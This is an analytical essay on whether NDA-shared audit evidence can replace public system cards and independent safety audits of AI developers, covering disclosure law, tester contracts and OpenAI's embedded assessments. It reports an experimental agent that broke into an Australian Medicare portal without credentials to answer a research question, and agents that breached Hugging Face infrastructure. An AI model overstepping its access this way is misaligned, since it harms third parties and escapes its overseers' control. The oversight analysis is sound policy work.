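Buyers also have to be suspicious enough when a developer withholds evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this kind of suspicion in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, knew a number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to guess it. Senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. They revealed high numbers and often hid lower ones, and many receivers who got no message guessed too high. Receivers became more suspicious when they got feedback round after round. A hospital that chooses a model every few years gets very little such feedback.

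Better standards and more experienced buyers could reduce all of these problems, but harm to people who aren't customers is a different problem. Unravelling starts when the best developer discloses its result to earn a higher price. Suppose an audit measures how much a model helps a stranger plan a cyberattack on somebody other than the customer. If customers would pay the same whatever the result, the best developer gains nothing by disclosing it, and even a tiny disclosure cost would keep every developer silent. Some customers might even prefer the worse model, since a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests may also refuse fewer harmless ones.

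Customers care about strangers to some extent. A university or a public hospital may have an ethics policy, and any company could be embarrassed by its supplier. A disaster might also lead a government to shut the model down. But in an ordinary purchase, customers weigh these concerns against price and quality, and strangers have no part in the decision.

The public doesn't buy much from developers, so a published card has to influence developers in some other way. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire and how they get on with regulators. Legislators and potential recruits can react to a published card, but they won't see one that the developer shows only to customers.

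### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident challenges the expectation that existing audit evidence will warn customers about a model's behaviour. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

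According to Information Age, the agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and ran commands on the server without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

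The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of old training runs, and on 10 September it told the agency, which hadn't noticed the breach. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

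Both dates fall within the period of OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report, which ends on 30 June 2026. Only people who have read that report know whether it mentions the incident, but judging by its published scope, it doesn't have to.

The audit covers particular products, and OpenAI's July 2026 list of them doesn't include experimental models or the environments where OpenAI trains them. The duty to disclose serious incidents applies only to the system that the report describes, so it may not cover an incident in a separate research environment.

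The four categories also concern what OpenAI has promised its customers about its own service. OpenAI had never promised to protect the files, which belonged to an Australian agency. Every control on patient records in ChatGPT for Healthcare could have been working perfectly when the agent broke into the portal.

OpenAI didn't know about the incident when the audit period ended. Auditors normally ask about important events up to the day they sign. Management may have known about the incident by then, but the public part of OpenAI's portal doesn't give the signing date. Even if management knew, the auditor would be interested only in events that affect the audited system.

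If the research environment shares network controls or monitoring with the commercial products, a weakness in one might count as a weakness in the other. A hospital with access to the report can check how the report draws the boundary between them and ask OpenAI about it. The hospital has good reason to do so, because an agent that will work inside its own systems could inherit the behavior of an earlier model that broke into a server to answer a question about skin medicines.

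A system card wouldn't have warned the hospital either. Developers write cards for models they release, and OpenAI didn't intend to release this one. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the public found out because OpenAI told the agency, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters. The case therefore supports publishing incidents as well as cards. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, but a customer it hasn't notified depends on what OpenAI or a victim chooses to make public.

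Audits could cover more of this than they do now. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and described stronger safeguards. It has blocked live internet access in these research environments, so models see stored copies of web pages, and it says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. An accountant could test both measures much as they would test the closing of old accounts. OpenAI would only have to include the research environments in its next audit.

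### What the law requires developers to disclose

California already prohibits developers of the largest models from fully replacing a public system card with confidential evidence. The state's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since 1 January 2026, and AGORA's online archive of AI laws has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

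Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a developer that sells only to business customers under NDA still must publish one. The report must give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

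Under SB 53, the developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is sensible because readers can at least see that something is missing, and a regulator that later suspects abuse can compare the published version with the full text. Customers have no right under SB 53 to see the redacted passages, although a developer could share them.

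The law requires only summaries, though, so a developer could probably comply by publishing a few pages and moving the rest of today's card to its trust portal. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model's tendency to invent doses doesn't meet that definition, and from what has been reported, the Medicare breach doesn't either.

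For the same reason, the breach probably didn't fall under California's rule that developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. One part covers models that deceive their own developer to get round its controls, and nothing OpenAI has said suggests this happened. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so neither customers nor the public can read them.

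New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 commentary on Mondaq. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the duty to publish, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident.

European law gives some customers a right to documents that the public doesn't get. Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. It must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

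Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Safety test results aren't on the list, but appear in the documentation that developers of the most powerful models must keep for the authorities. A software company that builds a medical summariser can therefore ask where the training data came from, but to get the model's error rates it would have to argue that the general wording about limitations covers them. A hospital that buys the finished summariser has no claim under this article, because it isn't building an AI system.

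The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to answer requests for information from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. They also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They have to publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive material. On paper, California's duty to publish is firmer, but the EU code provides more information to customers and regulators.

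### What developers leave out in public

One argument for replacement is that the public would lose little, because public documents are already thin. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, partly supports this. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish most of the information the index covers and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose from being copied than the developers of the leading models.

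In the index's file on OpenAI, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the first 29 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. OpenAI scored on just one of them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It didn't disclose the size of its training data, the computing power it used or the energy the final training run consumed. The o3 card mentions "rigorous filtering" of the data, but the researchers gave no credit for that because the phrase doesn't show what OpenAI filtered out or how.

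These gaps are mostly about how OpenAI built the model, while its system cards are mostly about how the model behaved in tests, so the gaps are a poor reason to withdraw the cards. Confidential documents could help fill them, though. Under Annex XII, a European software company should be able to learn more about the origin of a model's training data than OpenAI has told the public.

Some of this secrecy has an obvious commercial purpose, since a competitor could learn a lot from the size of the training data or the computing power behind a model. Other omissions are harder to explain. One indicator is whether any financially independent organisation has direct access to the training data, and OpenAI could have answered with a name or "no".

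## Whether confidential evidence can replace an independent safety audit

Whether audit evidence shared under an NDA can replace an independent safety audit depends more on how much control the developer keeps over the examination than on secrecy. An outside group could examine a model thoroughly, reach its own conclusions and show them to only a few people. The evidence might look like a closer substitute for such an audit than for a system card, because a SOC 2 report comes from an outside auditor, while a developer writes its own system card.

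### What makes an audit independent

An audit's independence can depend on who chooses the auditor, sets the scope, grants access, selects the method, pays for the work, controls the conclusions or decides what is published. The table compares a SOC 2 report, which concerns security, with the safety audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| | SOC 2 report shared under an NDA | Proposed safety audit |
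|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses | Standard terms stop the developer from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Scope | The developer chooses the products and most of the categories | The whole company, including models it uses only internally |
| Access | Enough to test the listed controls | Can include model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews |
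| Method | The auditor chooses the tests, but the developer writes the controls | The auditor sets its own measures and can change the scope if problems emerge |
| Payment | The developer pays | The auditor discloses financial ties, and the industry looks for other ways to pay |
| Conclusions | The auditor decides | The auditor decides, after the developer has had a chance to correct factual errors |
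| Publication | The developer decides which customers see the report, within the auditor's restriction | Outsiders get a summary or a redacted version |

The developer can't rewrite the accountant's opinion in a SOC 2 report, so the report's conclusions are its main strength as a substitute for an independent safety audit. Its main weakness is its scope, which doesn't include how a model behaves.

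A developer could hire an outside group to find out how often its model invents doses, give the group everything it asks for, and let it write what it likes, but show the report only to customers under NDA. This report would be far more useful to the hospital than a SOC 2 report. However, the developer could still choose which reports its customers see.

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and any competent audit group has a 25% chance of missing it. If the developer commissions one review and shows customers the result whatever it is, they get false reassurance 25% of the time. If it commissions three reviews and shows customers only a clean one, it has a clean one to show 1 − 0.75^3, or about 58%, of the time, assuming the groups miss the fault independently. This selection misleads customers even if all three groups did honest work.

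The developer could fix this without publishing all three reports. It could announce each review before it starts, or let the group tell anyone who asks that it did a review and whether it found a serious fault. An auditor without even that right can't correct a developer that misdescribes its findings.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company.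 At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper says neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every agent it runs internally. An AAL-1 auditor might read a description of the monitoring and test one model. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview staff and check records to see whether the monitoring covered every agent. An AAL-4 auditor would need to rule out that the developer was hiding some agents from the audit.

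The levels rate the audit rather than the developer, so an AAL-2 audit that found poor safeguards would still be better evidence than a favourable AAL-1 audit. They also don't depend on who reads the report, so a confidential audit could reach AAL-2. But if the auditor can't speak publicly, outsiders have to rely on the developer's claim about which level the audit reached.

The paper also proposes that each conclusion come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, a major new model might trigger a new review. This would improve on yearly security reports, but the hospital would need to be told when a conclusion had lapsed, because a PDF it had already saved would not update.

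The paper's plan to keep full reports from customers makes sense, because a report that thousands of them can download is unlikely to stay secret. But customers could get a version between the full report and the public summary, with the findings on the products they use, the conditions attached to those findings and the problems that remain open. This version would leave out the details that would help an attacker.

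### Whether buyers and insurers could demand audits

Business customers helped make SOC 2 reports common by asking for them, and they could try to do the same for safety audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their own purchasing, with particularly strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to buy only from developers that have explicit cover for those risks. An insurer that offers this cover could then ask for an audit before setting a price.

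The insurer would have a reason to be strict, as AIUC's founders argue, but its losses stop at the policy limit. If the policy pays at most $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one, so it has little financial reason to find out which a model might cause. Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC, so it isn't a neutral source on what insurance can achieve.

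Governments are more promising because they are also responsible for people who aren't customers. A single hospital has little bargaining power with OpenAI, but a public health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals could make an audit a condition of the contract and insist that the auditor be free to publish a summary.

Demand can also produce bad audits if buyers only check that a report exists, as complaints about cheap, near-identical SOC 2 reports suggest. To prevent this, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an audit firm's accreditation. It would be modeled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

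### What OpenAI's contracts let testers publish

Developers usually give outside testers access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with groups that test models before release. These contracts concern model safety, not the protection of customers' data.

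Under one contract excerpt, a tester must submit any publication about its work to OpenAI for written approval before release, and must leave out confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing. Confidential information includes what the tester learns about OpenAI's technology and business, the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research results from models that OpenAI has released to the public.

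OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and make sure they are accurate. It points to reports that METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular published after such reviews. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for withholding approval, so a tester with an accurate but embarrassing finding would have to rely on OpenAI choosing to let it be published.

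OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers may still have a reason to please it because OpenAI decides whom to invite next time.

An accountant who audits how OpenAI handles passwords therefore has more control over their conclusions than someone who tests, under these terms, whether a model could help make a biological weapon. This makes the accountant's evidence more independent, even though the public has more at stake in the weapons test.

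The approval requirement was still in use in June 2026. At the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers who know about OpenAI's influence can allow for it, but it helps them more if the evaluator also says whether it had to leave out anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from cases it identified, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

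### Redactions in the Hugging Face report

Redaction causes disputes because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about a model's risks, according to a person familiar with AI companies' past dealings with evaluators (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

The best-documented case is the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine what had happened. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Similarly, an accountant who checks a sample of departing employees might never notice that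 the list it was drawn from is incomplete.

The researchers also had far more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned in their report had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. This limited what the public could learn, as did the redactions.

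OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

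Readers can be told where OpenAI removed a passage, but they will find it harder to detect a change of tone. Researchers may also leave something out to avoid scaring off the next developer, without OpenAI having to ask, and readers would not know. If a bank got the unredacted report under NDA, it could read the removed passages, but it still couldn't tell what the researchers had softened or never written.

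METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing this. Their worry was reasonable, since a developer that regrets inviting investigators can choose not to invite them again. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to hold back.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning to use embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices.

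They seem to have taken a different position in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second seems fairly modest, but the first could discourage employees from talking frankly.

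Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

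Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks. But Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, which is consistent with the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025. If OpenAI's reply holds in practice, it describes a real change from those excerpts, because a right to redact is much narrower than a right to approve.

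Anthropic's exception for new evaluators is harder to defend. A newcomer may well misunderstand how Claude works, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on the draft, without a veto. When Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, it had not yet worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. A customer who wants to rely on Faculty's work should ask whether Anthropic had to approve it.

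Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the developers, and protection from retaliation. Evaluators need that protection because a developer can punish them without changing their reports, by denying them future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

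*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for assessors, also from September, give developers time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, and security researchers commonly give software companies time for the same reason. But the delay needs a fixed end, or a developer could postpone an awkward report by taking longer to fix the problem.

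### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Two of them are Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside those models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Staff and time | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
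| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training | Not announced | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A team on site for six weeks from early December | A report that covers only released models |
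| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Some findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The assessors will see much more than a customer does. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it gives them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs.

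OpenAI still decides how much access the auditors get. It can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

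Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo found a serious weakness without seeing the evidence for it, which is less useful than a full report but much more useful than no disclosure.

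Apollo's agreement also has a rule about "attestation", OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an employee said. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check before a training run. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the records of the run. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is essential because the rule, while protecting OpenAI from rumors, also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish employees' damaging statements about it.

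Transluce is more financially independent of its subject than an ordinary auditor, since OpenAI doesn't pay it and covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. But it has less control over who does the work, because OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out a process for escalating disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation behind OpenAI.

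The same committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Customers will again get only the public version, which can't include any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal model, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the committee would learn of it but patients, hospitals and other governments would not. This is close to the division that Brundage and colleagues propose.

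Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a hospital shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

### The critics and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State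 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

These limits matter most when an assessor doesn't know what to look for. Von Arx says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An employee worried about a training run may also be reluctant to speak if the company will hear about the conversation first.

Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent when OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also notes that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wanted evaluators, ideally, to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

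Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the company promised too much and is quietly backing away from it. OpenAI has since fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He may hold a grudge, but he knows from experience what outside investigators need.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for them to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

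The critics are right about the promise. OpenAI has a fair point about standards, but it didn't need an industry standard to let assessors read Slack. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access. That seems a reasonable compromise for a pilot, because Apollo will at least see models during training and internal use, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. The compromise will look worse if later agreements keep the same restrictions.

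Customers probably benefit more when an auditor is allowed to explain the limits of its audit than when they get a longer confidential report. If Apollo writes that it couldn't check whether OpenAI's monitoring covers every internal agent, the hospital knows to ask OpenAI about this. It would have less reason to ask if it got a 200-page report under NDA that left out the gap.

### Who receives the results under audit laws and the White House accord

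A law could settle some of these questions instead of leaving them to negotiation. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, because legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Two other California bills deal with how to organise audits. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The private bodies' annual reports to the attorney general and the legislature would have given the state a general picture of the risks, but the bill would not have given customers a right to read the assessment of a particular model. The defence would also have made it more important to know who was paying the certifier, since a lenient certificate could have caused an injured person to lose their case.

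AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, concerns the auditors. As introduced, it would require anyone who performs a state-mandated AI audit to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public look up enrolled auditors and report misconduct. The audit report would go to the company under audit, so a hospital could check the auditor's standing but would still have to ask the developer for the report.

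A legal duty to have an audit, the approach associated with Illinois's SB 315, means the developer can't choose whether to give auditors access. That would ease the worry that affected METR and Redwood's drafting. But the duty is of limited use to outsiders unless someone other than the developer also has a right to read the result.

In late September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Trump has called it "morally binding". Reuters reports that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so the companies can apparently decide who carries them out and who reads the findings. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but it picked the assessors and negotiated the terms with them.

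A court could force more disclosure than the accord does. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Parties to a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from each other, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published allow testers to make court-ordered disclosures. The state's lawyers might therefore read unredacted findings that no hospital or bank has seen, although a judge could keep them out of the public record.

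## What cannot be shared when weights and evaluations are sensitive

OpenAI's embedded assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models that customers should not expect to receive. Developers have good reasons to keep much of this material secret, but they can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. To tell the difference, a customer can ask who would suffer if it leaked and whether anyone could repair the damage.

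### Six kinds of sensitive material

An NDA makes customers more careful, and the developer can sue one that breaks it. But a court can't retrieve every copy of a leaked file, and the NDA doesn't bind a stranger who downloads it. An NDA also protects less as more customers receive the document. Suppose 1,000 customers hold it, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With ten customers, it is about 1%.

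A leak of model weights can't be undone, because the developer can't switch off a copy that someone else is running. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites this as an example of accidental exposure. A developer that keeps its weights secret shouldn't give them to customers as evidence on any terms, and a hospital can evaluate a medical summariser without them.

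The details of how a developer protects its weights include who can access the storage and which weaknesses remain unfixed. If these details leak, a thief may use them before the developer can change its passwords and fix the weaknesses. An NDA is enough protection for the general description of controls in a SOC 2 report, but not for a list of unfixed weaknesses, which is why customers usually get only a summary of a penetration test.

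Some test content is dangerous in itself. If a tester checks whether a model could help make a biological weapon, the records may contain answers that would help someone make one. A leak would harm strangers, and a customer such as a hospital could not compensate them. Customers shouldn't get these records even under an NDA, and a hospital's security team would have no use for them. Prompts that get past a model's filters are less sensitive, because they lose most of their value to an attacker once the developer fixes the filter. An NDA is enough protection for sharing them after the fix.

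A leak of unused test questions mainly damages the test. If the questions reach the open web, they may enter the training data of the next model, which could then score well from memory. The tester can write new questions, but this takes time, and the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. An NDA with a few careful readers is probably enough protection against leaks by customers. The developer is also a risk, because it shouldn't see the questions in advance, yet they pass through its servers during the test. OpenAI says it has given outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", which should mean that it doesn't keep their prompts.

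NDAs work best for trade secrets such as training methods, because a leak mostly causes financial loss, which a court can compensate. Careless handling can still expose those secrets. According to a press report that Hurel and colleagues cite, a contractor used an open-access folder to store guidance on which websites to use for tuning Anthropic's models, although the report found no sign of misuse. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, information stops being confidential once it becomes public through no fault of the tester, so one careless tester could free all the others to discuss it.

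Audit files can also contain other customers' data. An auditor who checks whether the developer deletes conversations on time might keep example conversations from one hospital, whose patients never agreed to let a competing hospital's staff read them. The developer can't solve this with an NDA, because it has no right to share the records for this purpose and can't undo the disclosure once someone has read them. The customer needs only a count, such as 25 of 25 conversations deleted on time, which the auditor can give without sharing the conversations.

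### Security reasons and commercial reasons

A developer withholds information for security reasons when it could help someone attack the developer or harm other people, and for commercial reasons when a competitor could profit from it. An NDA with a hospital largely deals with the commercial concern, because the hospital doesn't compete with OpenAI. It does much less for security, because an attacker could steal the document from the hospital's email.

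Security and commercial reasons for secrecy are easy to confuse because the same fact can be sensitive for both. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", which means learning enough to build a similar model. They also rate it as a medium risk for tampering, since an attacker who knows how the developer trains its models can plan how to poison the data. A developer that refuses to name its data sources can therefore truthfully cite security even if it is mainly worried about competitors.

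A developer can easily claim that a result is too sensitive to share when it is only embarrassing. Suppose a summariser gives the wrong dose in 3% of test summaries. That figure wouldn't help anyone break into the developer's systems or copy its model, so the developer has no good security reason to hide it. A customer can check whether the developer also withholds favourable results. If it published the error rate for its last model but says the new model's rate is too sensitive, the new rate is probably worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

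Some results help attackers. If a published test shows that a model's filters work badly in one language, attackers will switch to that language. The developer could publish the overall failure rate immediately and name the language after fixing the problem.

### What missing details cost the reader

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave a safe response 90% of the time and says nothing else because the test is confidential. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 60% to 98% if the tester made ten requests, and about 88% to 92% if the tester made 1,000.

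These figures come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A hospital that doesn't know *n* could easily choose the wrong product. If one developer reports 90% from ten trials and another reports 88% from 1,000, the first product's true rate could be as low as 60%, while the second's is very probably above 85%. The number of trials can also be misleading, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent, and ten rewordings of the same request provide little more evidence than one.

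The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts to get dangerous instructions, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Someone who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9^20). The developer could honestly report that the filter stopped 90% of attempts, or that it stopped only 12% of attackers who tried 20 times. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the second figure would probably be lower.

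A score also means different things depending on whether the model's safeguards were on. OpenAI says that organisations assessing cyber and biological risks tested its models both ways. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing with them off gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. A reader who doesn't know which test produced a score might badly misjudge it.

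### Facts to disclose without the questions

A developer can disclose the following facts about a confidential test without revealing any of its questions. The examples describe an imaginary test of whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

| Fact | Example | What the reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,000 different requests | How much the score could be due to chance |
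| Model version | The version on sale since 1 October | Whether the result applies to the product the reader uses |
| Safeguards | One run with filters on, one with them off | Whether the score describes an ordinary user or a thief |
| Scoring rule | A partly helpful answer counts as unsafe | What "safe" means |
| Effort | Six testers for three weeks, up to 20 attempts at each request | How determined an attacker the test imitates |
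| Known gaps | English only, no uploaded documents | What the reader should test for itself |

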